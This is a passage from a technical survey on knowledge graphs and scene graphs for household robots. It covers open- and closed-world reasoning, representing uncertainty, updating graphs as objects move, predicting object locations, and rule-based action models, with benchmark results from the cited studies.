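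In one test building, with 31 rooms and 388 objects, these rules expanded 2,908 stated triples to 19,394, so the database derived about 85% of the final graph. Much of what it derived is repetition. In another example from Nam and colleagues, two new triples record that a key exists and that it is inside a flower vase. The inferences they list include nine new triples, but these give only three new locations: the key's bedroom, floor and building. The other six repeat this information in the opposite direction or under a second relation name. The repetition is still useful because a program can find everything in the bedroom by querying one relation instead of tracing each object through vases and shelves.

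Inference multiplies errors in the same way. If the key were really in a vase in another room, at least five of the nine derived triples would be false. Nam and colleagues took their facts from a benchmark's annotations rather than sensors, so their experiments don't show how much damage such errors do.

### When the graph has no triple about the knife

Suppose the graph has a node for drawer_2 but no triple that puts a knife in it. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that is neither stored nor derivable is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, it is false. The choice changes what a robot does:

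| Question | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a knife in drawer_2? | Unknown | No |
| Where should the robot look for a knife? | drawer_2 is still a candidate | Not in drawer_2 |
| Can a toddler safely open the drawer? | Not until someone has checked | Yes, as far as knives go |

The closed-world answer is dangerous if nobody has looked inside the drawer, but the open-world answer is unhelpful when the robot has just found it empty. To record that the drawer is empty, the robot would have to store a separate negative fact for knives, forks, screwdrivers and everything else that is not there.

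General knowledge graphs need the open-world reading because they are missing many facts. According to *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015), Freebase, a large public graph, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Missing facts also matter in a kitchen. In an example from *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023), a table lists foods and their allergens. Under the closed-world assumption, a query for gluten-free products returns soy sauce, cream and peanuts, but the soy sauce and cream may contain gluten that nobody has entered yet.

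Databases, Prolog and planning programs usually assume a closed world, and *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (2026) explains that they do so to make reasoning computationally easier. A robot may therefore use open-world and closed-world assumptions at once. KnowRob, for example, stores its facts in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard language for ontologies, which assumes an open world. But it answers queries through Prolog, which treats a statement as false if it cannot find a proof.

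OntoPlan can use the closed-world reading safely because it assumes that the graph contains everything in the building. When a user asked for a skateboard when there was none, the system replied that it couldn't find one and asked whether it might be somewhere else. In a real home, a missing node might only mean that the robot had not yet opened the cupboard containing the object.

*Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) discusses Raymond Reiter's 1978 result that a closed world can also produce contradictions. Suppose someone tells the robot that the mug is either in the dishwasher or in the sink. Because neither location is stored or derivable as a fact, the robot concludes that the mug is in neither place, which contradicts what it was told. Rules like the three above cannot cause this problem, because each concludes a single definite fact. But a plain triple cannot express "either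 the dishwasher or the sink" at all.

The usual compromise is the local closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false only where someone has declared the record complete. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, define the answer to a question $q$ as follows:

$$\text{answer}(q) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } q \text{ is stated or derivable,} \\ \text{false} & \text{if } q \text{ is explicitly denied,} \\ \text{false} & \text{if } q \text{ is missing and its relation is complete,} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

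A robot would need to mark completeness more finely than one relation at a time, since it may know everything in one drawer and nothing about the next. It could mark its record of a drawer as complete after looking inside, but the mark would be wrong if a tea towel covered a knife, and the robot could no longer rely on it once someone else had used the drawer.

Language models often get this distinction wrong, which matters because many robot systems pass facts from a graph to a language model as text. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 short scenarios in areas such as hospital access and robot operations. They gave each scenario to six models in three versions, with the prompt stating whether to treat missing facts under an open, closed or locally closed world. The right answer depended on that rule in 192 of the scenarios. Llama 4 Scout got all three versions right in 18% of these, the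 lowest share, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 99%, the highest. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94% of all the questions correctly but got all three versions right in only 77% of the 192 scenarios.

The most common mistake was answering "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relation complete. When the models had to choose an action, four of the six requested more information in 21% to 39% of the cases where they should have refused, and Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%. The scenarios came from templates, and the test included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so other systems may do better. The definition above is easy to program, so it is safer to have ordinary software work out whether a fact is false or unknown and give the language model the result.

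### Relations among three or more things

A triple links two things, but many facts about a kitchen involve more. Suppose the robot moves bottle_3 from the cabinet to the counter, and later from the sink to the shelf. Four triples could record that the bottle moved from the cabinet, from the sink, to the counter and to the shelf. The same triples would also describe moves from the cabinet to the shelf and from the sink to the counter, because nothing connects each starting point to its destination.

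The World Wide Web Consortium, or W3C, maintains the Resource Description Framework (RDF), the standard format for triples. Its specification acknowledges that RDF can express relations among more than two things only indirectly. Noy and Rector (2006), in *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web*, describe patterns for doing so. A common one creates a node for the event itself:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
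|---|---|---|
| move_1 | moved_object | bottle_3 |
| move_1 | from | cabinet_1 |
| move_1 | to | counter_1 |

A node move_2 holds the second journey, and either node can also store a time. RoboEarth's detection events link an object to a position and a time in the same way. However, one fact now takes several triples, and every program that reads or deletes the fact has to handle this pattern.

Some facts have no natural event to turn into a node. W3C's *ArgumentList* gives the example of Chicago lying between New York and Los Angeles, and puts the two outer cities in a list. In the kitchen, the relation "between" might link bottle_3 to the list (toaster, kettle). A query for the list (kettle, toaster) would then find nothing unless the program also tries the reverse order.

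### Numbers, shapes and contact

Bheemaiah and Yang's graph for obstacles on the road divides mass into "heavy" and "light". Wherever the cutoff is, these labels don't show how much two masses differ. If "heavy" starts at 5 kilograms, a 4.9-kilogram box is light, while boxes of 5.1 and 50 kilograms are both heavy. The graph also has only one impulse value per type, which ignores speed, although hitting the same box at 90 kilometres per hour instead of 30 roughly triples the impulse.

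A triple can hold a number instead of a label, as in (bottle_3, mass_kg, 0.3), but ontology rules generally cannot calculate with it. Suppose bottle_3 can hold 0.75 litres and the robot's arm can lift 1 kilogram. The arm can lift the empty bottle, but not the bottle full of water, which weighs 1.05 kilograms. The graph needs a separate program to calculate this weight by multiplying the volume by the density of water and adding the weight of the bottle.

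Shape is harder still, because no short list of numbers describes it completely. The triple (mug_2, has_part, handle_2) doesn't tell a robot whether its fingers fit through the handle. Cyc, one of the largest hand-built knowledge bases, has the same gap. Tenorth and Beetz point out in *Knowledge Processing for Autonomous Robot Control* that Cyc classifies grasping as a kind of holding but does not specify where to stand, which grasp to use or how much force to apply. They attribute this to Cyc having been built for understanding text.

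The usual workaround is to link the node to a 3D model and leave the geometry to other software. *Ontological Physics-based Motion Planning for Manipulation* (2017) divides the work this way. Its ontology records which objects are fixed, which ones the robot may move and which parts it may push, such as only the front or rear of a car-like object. These triples narrow the search for a motion planner, which works out the actual pushes with simulated physics, so the graph does not represent the contact itself.

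### Exceptions and degrees of belief

A knowledge graph might state that all bottles can hold liquid, even though bottle_7 has a hole in it. In OWL, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, so a reasoner still infers that bottle_7 can hold liquid because it is a bottle. Adding the opposite fact by hand creates a contradiction. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so this one exception can make inference over the whole graph unreliable.

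Prolog programmers handle this with an "unless" rule: a bottle can hold liquid unless the software can show that it leaks. This is the closed-world assumption again, since the rule treats a bottle that nobody has examined as leak-free. That is a reasonable default for bottles but a bad one for knives in drawers, so programmers have to choose the default separately for each rule.

Kümpel (2024) describes a robot that is asked for milk but sees only an apple on a table. Since milk is perishable and usually stored in a fridge, the robot can infer that it should search for a fridge. Exceptions do no harm when this knowledge only guides a search, but a strict rule that all milk is in a fridge would conflict with a carton of milk on the breakfast table.

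Plain triples also cannot express how certain a relation is, as Noy and Rector point out. The triple (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1) is the same whether the robot saw the bottle a minute ago or guessed from a blurred image. As with events, a separate node for the statement can carry a probability, but ordinary inference rules ignore it. A conclusion that rests on several uncertain triples is usually less certain than any one of them, but the derived triple does not show this.

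KnowRob turns uncertain estimates into facts by keeping the most probable value. *KnowRob 2.0* (Beetz, Beßler and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the robot's own position. A filter in the control program maintains probabilities for many possible positions, and the robot's official belief is the most probable one. The same method could mislead a robot about objects. If the probability that bottle_3 is in cabinet_1 is 45%, in cabinet_2 30% and in cabinet_3 25%, the robot would store the fact (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1), which is more likely false than true.

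Some systems calculate with the probabilities instead. Paulius and Sun describe ProbCog, which uses Bayesian and Markov logic networks. These networks attach probabilities or weights to logical relations, so the software can work out how likely a conclusion is. This takes much more memory, as it did for the Bayesian logic network in the comparison by Daruna and colleagues.

### A vocabulary fixed in advance

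An ontology can only describe things using the types and relations its designers defined. OntoPlan defines its vocabulary in both the ontology and a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for describing objects, actions and goals to a planning program. Every type and relation has the same name in both, so the planner can read the current state directly from the graph.

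Nam and colleagues acknowledge that extending this design takes manual work. A new building needs only new facts as long as the existing types, relations and actions suffice. If the robot learns to wipe tables, however, somebody has to add types such as Sponge and states such as "wet" to both the ontology and the PDDL file, write the conditions and effects of wiping, and keep the two consistent.

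In *Memory Nets* (2019), Eggert, Deigmöller and colleagues argued that a relation name such as "isMadeOf" is meaningful to the person who chose it but is an arbitrary string to the software, so a robot cannot invent a useful new relation by itself. They proposed a graph with only seven kinds of link, such as "has part", "has property" and "transforms to", each defined by the operations that software can perform on it. A concept like a material is then a pattern of links tied to things the robot can measure, and the robot could in principle build new patterns from old ones. They described extending a robot's knowledge during operation as an unsolved problem, and they presented a design for doing so but did not demonstrate it on a working robot.

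### Computing facts on demand

KnowRob avoids several of these limits by not storing every fact as a triple. Its documentation page *Reasoning using computables* gives two reasons for not storing spatial relations. Their number grows quickly as objects are added, and most will never matter. The system would also have to check which relations still hold every time an object moves.

Tenorth and Beetz's system stores each object's position and size and attaches a small program to relations such as "on top of", which calculates the answer when someone asks what is on the counter. A simple version would check whether the bottom of the bottle is within a centimetre of the counter's surface and whether its centre lies above the counter. The system also stores the time of every sighting. To find out whether the bottle was on the counter at noon, it takes the last sighting of each object before noon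 and compares their positions. The program returns its answer as a triple, so the rest of the query can use it like a stored fact.

The later KnowRob 2.0 extends this to facts about the robot's abilities. For example, the robot should believe that it can reach an object if its motion planner can find a collision-free path to it. A fixed triple could not represent this, because the answer can change when the robot or a chair moves. KnowRob 2.0 can also answer questions by simulating the scene. Beetz and colleagues write that much of their knowledge base exists "only virtually", although from the outside it looks like an ordinary set of logical facts.

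Triples are a poor way to store a changing physical scene. Tenorth and Beetz keep the original measurements because converting them into symbols too early loses information. In this design, triples remain useful as a format for questions and answers, but the answers come mostly from programs that use the stored positions and shapes. The program, rather than the ontology, then defines "on top of", so another robot with a different program can give a different answer to the same question.

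Programs that calculate facts on demand still need thresholds and have to handle missing information. The average camera error in the Functional-SLAM experiments was 33 millimetres, and with a tolerance of one centimetre, a position error that large could make the bottle appear to float above the counter. If a motion planner stops before finding a path, the robot concludes that the object is out of reach, which is another closed-world answer. KnowRob 2.0 draws on several sources that can contradict each other, so Beetz and colleagues have it compute several possible answers and check each for plausibility and consistency. Its conclusions are therefore no longer guaranteed to follow from the stored facts.

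### KnowRob compared with an ordinary database

A robot may not need a logical reasoner if most of the computation happens outside the triples. Crespo, Barber and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Reasoning Systems for Semantic Navigation in Mobile Robots*, using a robot that drives to places people describe by purpose or content. They put the same knowledge into KnowRob and into a relational database, which stores facts in linked tables and answers through queries written in advance. They ran 13 kinds of query 100 times each on both systems.

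The two systems gave the same answers, apart from the order of items in some lists. The database took 2 to 4 milliseconds for each kind of query and KnowRob took 16 to 63, so the database was about 11 times faster on average. Two members of KnowRob's team, Beßler and Beetz, took part in the comparison, so a bias against KnowRob seems unlikely.

The test's physical world contained only a kitchen, an office, two chairs and a computer, so the results show little about how either system handles thousands of objects. Even KnowRob's slowest answer took less than a tenth of a second, a delay that hardly matters to a robot that then drives to another room. The database was fast partly because programmers had written its queries for these particular questions, and they described that work as neither simple nor intuitive. Crespo and colleagues preferred the database for navigation and KnowRob for general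 reasoning, based on their experience of using both.

One of their trials also shows why the open-world reading matters. When asked for a soft drink, the robot drove to the kitchen, because soft drinks are kept in refrigerators and refrigerators in kitchens. Its record of that kitchen contained no objects, so if it had treated the record as complete, it would have had no reason to go there.

### What logic offers in return

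The first advantage of inference with explicit rules is that a person can trace each conclusion back to its sources. If the system infers that bottle_3 is in the kitchen and the bottle is not there, one of the triples or rules used in the derivation must be wrong, and an engineer can check them one by one. Nam and colleagues list the kind of rule behind each of their example inferences. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) uses Prolog rules in KnowRob to compare the qualities of two plans as a basis for explaining how they differ. In KnowRob, tracing a conclusion can lead to a program such as the motion planner, which somebody then has to examine.

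A reasoner can also use declared rules to detect contradictions, such as a node that is both a table and a bed. But somebody has to declare that the two types exclude each other, because under the open-world assumption types may overlap unless a rule forbids it. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau, 2018) found that SUMO, a large general ontology, was missing almost 30% of its structural knowledge, which describes how types relate to each other. Treating the missing structural facts as false improved SUMO's performance on a benchmark of commonsense questions by more than 50%.

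The open-world assumption weakens other checks too. Suppose an ontology declares that an object can be in only one room, and the graph places bottle_3 in both kitchen_1 and bathroom_1. Instead of reporting an error, an OWL reasoner infers that kitchen_1 and bathroom_1 are two names for the same room, unless someone has declared them different. If the graph gives bottle_3 no room, the reasoner treats the room as existing but unknown. Developers who want an error in that case can use SHACL, a W3C language for checking whether a graph has the required entries. None of these checks finds a mistake that is consistent with the rest of the graph, such as a mug labelled as a drinking bottle.

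A query returns every match in the graph and nothing else, and its result stays the same until the graph changes. When a user asked OntoPlan for "all five books" from the living room, it found only three and asked whether to proceed with those. An exact count is useful in an inventory or a safety check, but the query counts nodes in the graph, so if the robot had mistaken two identical books for one, the count would be too low.

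## Keeping the graph correct as things move

When OntoPlan's robot carries a toothbrush into another room, its program reports the move, so the graph stays correct. But if a person takes bottle_3 out of the cabinet while the robot is charging, nothing reports the change, and (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1) stays in the graph along with every fact derived from it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives DynaMem, a map for mobile robots, as an example. A moved object keeps its old place in that map until a new observation shows that the place is empty, and DynaMem clears outdated entries only within two metres of the robot.

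### Moves in view and changes between visits

If the robot watches someone pick up the bottle, it can follow the bottle from image to image. At 30 images a second, a bottle carried at walking pace moves about 5 centimetres between images, so the robot can usually identify it by position alone. Lost & Found, one of the systems that Giberna and colleagues review, detects when a hand touches an object, follows the object and updates its links in the graph. If the person puts the bottle in a drawer, the graph records that the bottle is inside.

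If the bottle moves while the robot is away, the robot returns to find only an empty spot and perhaps a bottle somewhere else. Position no longer identifies the object, so the software has to rely on appearance. *OASIS-Map* (2026), which presents a method for comparing maps from separate visits, warns that partly hidden objects and inaccurate outlines make both matching objects and detecting changes less reliable.

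Giberna and colleagues also distinguish changes to the building itself, such as a new wall, which happen over days to years. Khronos, another system in their review, covers two of these timescales, with a fast process that handles movement in view and a slower one that looks for lasting changes and updates the long-term map. None of the systems they compare handles moving people, relocated objects and altered buildings together.

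### Three ways of storing time

Rotondi and colleagues describe three ways for a scene graph to represent change. One is to store a complete graph for every moment, which is convenient for training a neural network but copies everything that stayed the same. If a robot scans a laboratory with 28 tables, shelves and other fixed places 84 times, it stores 2,352 records of furniture that never moved.

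The software can instead create a new node for every sighting of an object. This preserves the history, but another process then has to identify which nodes represent the same object.

Most systems keep one node per object and change its attributes and links over time. This takes the least space, but each update overwrites the previous state, so a mistaken match can replace a correct record with a false one.

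*PBD-AG* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a compact graph with a history. The robot first explores and stores fixtures, such as tables and shelves, as a baseline that later updates don't overwrite. It then keeps one node per movable object and logs each change as an event, such as "add", "move" or "remove". A program can get a bottle's present location from the graph, and an engineer can check the log to see when the bottle changed shelves.

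### Match, confirm, move, delete

Bao and colleagues give exact rules for updating the graph. A newly detected object matches a stored one if both have the same type, their centres are less than 0.8 metres apart, and their image features are similar enough. If the matched object has moved at least 0.35 metres, the software logs a move. If it now stands on a different piece of furniture, the software also updates the link between the object and the furniture. A bottle carried across the room fails the distance test, but the software can still match it to its old node if it is the only object of its type and its appearance does not conflict with the stored object's.

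The software also keeps a probability $p$ that each object still exists, stored as log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each sighting adds 1.0 to $\ell$, and each miss subtracts 0.7, but only if the robot should have seen the object. To check whether it should have, the software projects points from the object's stored bounding box into the depth image. If the camera measures a surface well in front of a point, that point is blocked. The miss counts only if at least two points are visible.

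Suppose the bottle starts with a probability of 0.9. After five such misses, its probability is below 0.30, and the software withdraws the bottle from the graph that other programs use. After the sixth, the probability falls to 0.12 and the software logs a removal. It keeps the record in memory so the bottle can regain its old identity if it is detected again.

*DGSG-Mind* (2026) handles a move more crudely, by removing the object and adding it again under a new identity. Anything that other programs had attached to the old node, such as the bottle's owner, is lost unless they copy it across. The system updated its map correctly in 43 of 50 trials in which an object was added, moved or removed in front of a real robot. A move fails if either the removal or the addition fails. In one trial, the system correctly removed a controller from the map, but the detector missed the controller when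 it reappeared, and the system had no later chance to add it.

Deleting an object from the graph too early loses track of something that is still there, while deleting it too late can send the robot to look where the object no longer is. *LOST-3DSG* (2026) turns deletion off while the robot explores a new place, and afterwards removes missing objects or marks them as uncertain. For objects that move all the time, Rotondi and colleagues suggest storing less detail. The graph could record in a room's node that the room usually contains pens, instead of keeping a node for each pen.

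### One wrong match

Data association can fail even in a room where nothing moves. When things do move, a single wrong match can also falsify an object's history. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, describe a system called HiPer that matches objects between visits by the score

$$s = \cos(e_{\text{new}}, e_{\text{stored}}) + 0.25\,e^{-d^2/2}.$$

The first term compares the appearance of the two objects and is at most 1. In the second term, $d$ is the distance between them relative to the uncertainty of their positions. A pair can match if $s$ is at least 0.5, so two objects that look alike can match wherever they are in the building.

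Suppose mug_1 stands on a desk and an identical mug_2 on a shelf. Someone puts mug_1 in the dishwasher and mug_2 on the desk. If identical mugs score 0.95 for appearance, the mug on the desk scores 1.20 as mug_1 and about 0.95 as mug_2. The software records that mug_1 has not moved and that mug_2 is missing. Both records are wrong, even though the camera and detector worked perfectly. If the graph lists mug_1 as Anna's, the robot will bring her someone else's mug. When the real mug_1 comes out of the dishwasher, the software may match it to the missing mug_2, and the identities then stay swapped.

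HiPer also stores how often each object tends to move, and this record follows the object to its new location. After the swap, each mug has the other's record.

Errors can also spread upwards to rooms. Some systems estimate the positions of walls, objects and the robot together, so that each measurement helps to correct the others. Giberna and colleagues describe how such a system could match a passing person to a wall, which would shift the wall and distort the room built on it. This error is hard to find later. Software can reduce the risk by waiting for more sightings before it commits to a match, or by keeping several possible matches open. With the mugs, it could keep both matches open until a chip on one rim shows which mug it is.

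### The chance that an object is still in place

A robot often has to use a fact it has not checked recently. A persistence filter estimates the probability that an object is still where the robot last saw it. *PreSIST* (2026) separates this calculation into a survival curve, which lowers the probability as time passes, and a model of the detector, which changes it when the robot looks.

Suppose mugs stay in one place for two days on average and are equally likely to move at any hour. The probability that a mug is still in place after $t$ days is then $e^{-t/2}$, which reaches 0.5 after about 33 hours. The robot now looks and does not see the mug. Its detector misses a mug that is there 10% of the time ($P_M = 0.1$) and reports one that is not there 5% of the time ($P_F = 0.05$). With $p = 0.5$ before the look, the probability afterwards is

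$$p' = \frac{p\,P_M}{p\,P_M + (1-p)(1-P_F)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10.$$

If the robot had seen the mug, the probability would have risen to 0.95. A second miss immediately after the first would lower the probability from 0.10 to 0.01, but only if the two misses were independent. If a kettle hides the mug both times, the second look adds no information. Bao and colleagues' visibility check is meant to exclude such cases.

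*Perpetua* (2025) points out that the standard filter treats a vanished object as gone for good, while mugs come back. Giberna and colleagues describe a formula that allows for this:

$$r_k = p_S\,r_{k-1} + p_B\,(1 - r_{k-1}),$$

where $r_k$ is the probability that the object is there at step $k$, $p_S$ the chance that a present object stays, and $p_B$ the chance that an absent one appears. If a mug on the counter has an 80% chance of staying until the next day, and an absent one has a 30% chance of returning, the 0.10 after the failed look becomes about 0.35 a day later. The counter is then worth checking again.

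The survival curve usually comes from the object's type, but objects of the same type can move at very different rates. Some mugs travel every day, while others hold pens on the same desk for months. The type label may also be wrong. In Canh and colleagues' simulated data, CLIP, the image-and-text network that ConceptGraphs also uses, named the exact type for only about a third of the objects. HiPer therefore starts from the histories of training objects of similar appearance and size, then updates its estimate as it observes the object itself. The chance of staying one more day is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ grows with each day the object stays and $b$ with each move. In their example of a mug that stays two days on average, $a$ starts at 19.4 and $b$ at 12.6, which gives 0.61. After ten days in place, the chance rises to 0.70, but if the mug moves on five of the ten days, it drops to 0.58. HiPer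 predicted better than the older persistence filter in 116 of 120 simulated sequences.

### PredictiveGraphs

Many objects move in a routine, such as a mug that goes from the cupboard to the counter, then to the sink and back. A robot that learns the routine can predict where the mug will be at six o'clock instead of going to where it was at noon. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) presents PredictiveGraphs, a scene graph that does this.

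The graph links each movable object to every place where the robot has seen it, and each link carries a probability that changes with time. Two models compete to explain the observations at each place. In the persistence model $M_P$ the object is there and may leave, while in the emergence model $M_E$ it is away and may return. The software weighs them by

$$P(M \mid Y) \propto P(Y \mid M)^{\alpha(t)}\,P_t(M), \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\alpha_0 (t - t_N)}.$$

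$Y$ is all the sightings and misses at that place, and $t_N$ is the time of the last one. $P_t(M)$ comes from the routine, which the FreMEn method represents as a sum of repeating waves fitted to past observations. Right after the robot looks, $\alpha$ is 1 and the observations count fully. In the navigation tests, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.01 within half an hour, and from then on the choice of model depends almost entirely on the routine.

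The software calculates the probability of each link separately, so one mug can have a high probability in two places. The robot chooses the most probable place as its destination. If no place has a probability of at least 0.2, it treats the object as absent.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with three rooms, 28 fixed places such as tables and shelves, and 21 objects, including mugs, toys and a hairbrush. For three weeks they moved the objects by hand on a schedule and drove a robot through the rooms by remote control every two hours between 9:00 and 17:00, which produced 84 scans. They then ran 100 navigation trials with requests such as "Is there something useful to comb my hair?", set at times up to a week after the last map update. The robot had two attempts to come within a metre of the object and see it. If the object was absent, the right response was to give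 up.

| Method | Object had not moved (40) | Object had moved (40) | Object absent (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs (last known place) | 77.5% | 0% | 50% | 41% |
| DualMap (updates its map, no prediction) | 62.5% | 35% | 35% | 46% |
| HOMER (neural network that predicts moves) | 45% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| PredictiveGraphs | 70% | 65% | 75% | 69% |
| PredictiveGraphs, trained on the true schedule with 10% errors | 85% | 77.5% | 100% | 85% |

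PredictiveGraphs had the highest overall score of the methods that learned from the robot's own observations, but much of its lead over ConceptGraphs depends on the mix of trials. ConceptGraphs found 31 of the 40 objects that had not moved, while PredictiveGraphs found 28. At the measured success rates, if no objects were absent, the two methods would tie when about nine in ten of the requested objects had stayed in place. A map of last known places may work about as well in a home where people rarely move things. PredictiveGraphs' 14-point lead over HOMER is about twice its standard error, assuming the trials are independent, so it is probably real but could be much smaller.

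The last row shows how much recognition errors in the training data lowered success. When the software learned from a nearly correct schedule instead of its own labels, success rose from 69% to 85%. Recognition errors also lowered success in simulation. In 250 requests across ten simulated homes, PredictiveGraphs succeeded in 95.2% with perfect recognition of objects and in 71.6% with a realistic detector. A language model given the last 100 observations with their times reached 58.4% with the realistic detector. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues attribute its lower score to predicting how objects typically move rather than how they move in the particular home.

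As long as the routine held, the persistence and emergence models did not improve the overall score, and the full method and FreMEn alone both reached 71.6%. The models helped when the routine changed after training. With perfect recognition, the full method then succeeded in 83.2% of requests, compared with 72.0% for FreMEn alone. With the realistic detector, the difference was smaller, with success rates of 55.4% and 52.0%.

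The method also needs help that a home robot would not have. Someone has to draw and name a 3D box around every table and shelf before the robot starts, because an automatic detector found only some of them. This furniture must not move, and the software cannot predict that an object will go somewhere it has never been. The researchers also moved the objects on a schedule, which guaranteed a routine to learn. A family's habits are less regular, so results in a real home might be worse.

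### Acting on an outdated graph

A robot can also treat its graph as out of date and check the relevant parts while it works. *LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) starts with a stored graph of rooms, furniture and objects and marks every object as unseen. A language model then chooses one action at a time, and a program checks each action against the graph and corrects simple errors, for example by adding "open the cupboard" before "take the cup". To confirm where an object is, the language model can have the robot photograph a piece of furniture, and a VLM lists the objects on or in it. The software then replaces the unseen objects recorded there with those the VLM found.

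Onishchenko and colleagues tested the system on 50 household tasks in each of two simulators. For half the tasks, they changed object positions in the stored graph so it no longer matched the scene. The table shows the share of tasks completed with two different models. SayPlan Lite, their simplified version of SayPlan, performed best among the planners that treat the stored graph as correct. ReAct acts step by step and looks for objects, but it works from a record of its past actions instead of a description of the scene.

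| Planner | VirtualHome, Llama 3.2 | VirtualHome, GPT-4o | OmniGibson, Llama 3.2 | OmniGibson, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayPlan Lite | 39% | 48% | 27% | 40% |
| ReAct | 30% | 22% | 33% | 41% |
| LookPlanGraph | 60% | 52% | 35% | 42% |
| LookPlanGraph with error-free graph updates | 92% | 86% | 74% | 71% |

LookPlanGraph came first in every column, but its lead was substantial only with Llama 3.2 in VirtualHome. With GPT-4o in OmniGibson it led by one or two points, which is too small a difference to mean anything on 50 tasks. In the last row, where the system received the correct objects instead of the VLM's list, success rose by 29 to 39 points, so reading the scene was a bigger obstacle than planning. GPT-4o listed the objects and their relations without mistakes for 44% of the pictures in VirtualHome and 59% in OmniGibson. It tended to undercount repeated objects, for example listing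 three apples when the picture showed eight. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 both date from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such errors.

Old information was still useful as a hint about where to start searching. Removing the stored object positions lowered the success rate from 62% to 51% on 29 office tasks where the graph was correct. Onishchenko and colleagues also tested the system in a real seven-room office, using a graph they had built by hand, and it completed 12 of 15 tasks. A person carried out each action and supplied the pictures, so the test covers the choice of actions but not a robot's grasping or driving.

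A robot should also update the graph with what it learns during a search. In an example from *CarryOn* (2026), a system for personal robot assistance, the stored memory places a Rubik's cube on a garage bench when it is actually on the dining table. The robot checks the bench, corrects the record, finds the cube and stores its new location. The next time someone asks for the cube, the robot goes straight to the table. A checking program enforces these updates by rejecting any new plan that does not first store what the robot has just discovered.

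### One estimate, short trials and unchecked labels

Rotondi and colleagues note that most scene graphs still represent a single version of the world, even though objects can be hidden, matches can be ambiguous and the future is uncertain. They add that researchers have paid little attention to representing several possibilities at once. PredictiveGraphs is a partial exception because it assigns a probability to each place where an object might be.

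Giberna and colleagues trace one cause to how robots combine two kinds of graph. A factor graph estimates the positions of the robot and landmarks from many noisy measurements, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Most systems then build the scene graph on top and drop the uncertainty. If a bottle's estimated position is near the edge of the counter and accurate only to within 10 centimetres, the bottle may well be on the stool beside the counter, but the graph records only (bottle_3, on, counter_1).

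Rotondi and colleagues find that researchers have mostly demonstrated time-varying graphs over limited periods, and that many of these graphs keep growing as data accumulates. Running one for months or years would require summarising or discarding old records, but many current rules for this rely on geometry and ignore which facts a later task might need.

Checks between visits also focus mostly on geometry. Suppose the robot describes an object on the shelf as "a silver flask" on Monday and "a small vase" on Tuesday. The position is the same and the size is about the same. According to Rotondi and colleagues, few systems compare the two descriptions. The difference might be a recognition error, or someone might have swapped the objects. If so, the changed label would be the only evidence of the swap.

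Giberna and colleagues also found no system that monitors the graph while a plan is running and replans when a change makes the next step impossible. If someone empties the dishwasher after the robot has planned to fetch a cup from it, the robot finds out only when it opens the door. LookPlanGraph reduces this problem by choosing one action at a time. Giberna and colleagues also found no standard test of how much a robot's success falls as its map becomes less accurate. LookPlanGraph takes a small step toward one by comparing graph updates from a VLM with error-free updates. In the best case, the robot succeeded 60% of the time with the VLM's updates and 92% with error-free ones.

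## Predicting what an action will change

LookPlanGraph's robot has to open a cupboard to see what is inside. A robot that could predict the results of its actions could compare several actions before moving and avoid those that would break or spill something. Fung and colleagues describe how a robot would use a world model in this strict, predictive sense. The model calculates how the scene would develop under each candidate plan, and a second program scores the outcomes. The robot then takes the first step of the best plan and repeats the process with a new observation.

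A robot can't predict what an action will change from stored facts alone, because they describe the present, and inference rules such as inheritance only add more facts about the same moment. Many graphs that change over time record a change only after it has happened. *MomaGraph*, for example, may start with links from several stove knobs to one burner. After the robot has turned a knob and seen the result, the software removes the links that don't match it. In the notation of the first section, this is the update $U$ without the prediction $F$. Rotondi and colleagues note that most research tracks objects through time and that few researchers have studied how a scene will develop.

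*An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (Sakçak and Verdoja, 2026) defines a system whose states are all the possible scene graphs. A transition function takes a graph and an action and returns the next graph. A scene graph with such a function meets the strict definition of a world model. The function can be hand-written rules, rules that software learns from experience, a neural network, or a physics simulator.

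### Rules written by hand

In PDDL, as *GraSP-VLA* (2025) summarises it, an action has parameters, which are the things involved, preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For a graph, a programmer can write the effects as a list of triples to delete and a list of triples to add. Two actions are enough to get the bottle out of the cabinet:

| | Open cabinet_1 | Take bottle_3 from cabinet_1 |
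|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | (robot_1, near, cabinet_1), (cabinet_1, state, closed), (right_hand, state, empty) | (robot_1, near, cabinet_1), (cabinet_1, state, open), (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1), (right_hand, state, empty) |
| Delete | (cabinet_1, state, closed) | (bottle_3, inside, cabinet_1), (right_hand, state, empty) |
| Add | (cabinet_1, state, open) | (right_hand, holds, bottle_3) |

If $s$ is the set of triples that hold now, the predicted set after action $a$ is

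$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a), \qquad \text{provided that } \text{pre}(a) \subseteq s.$$

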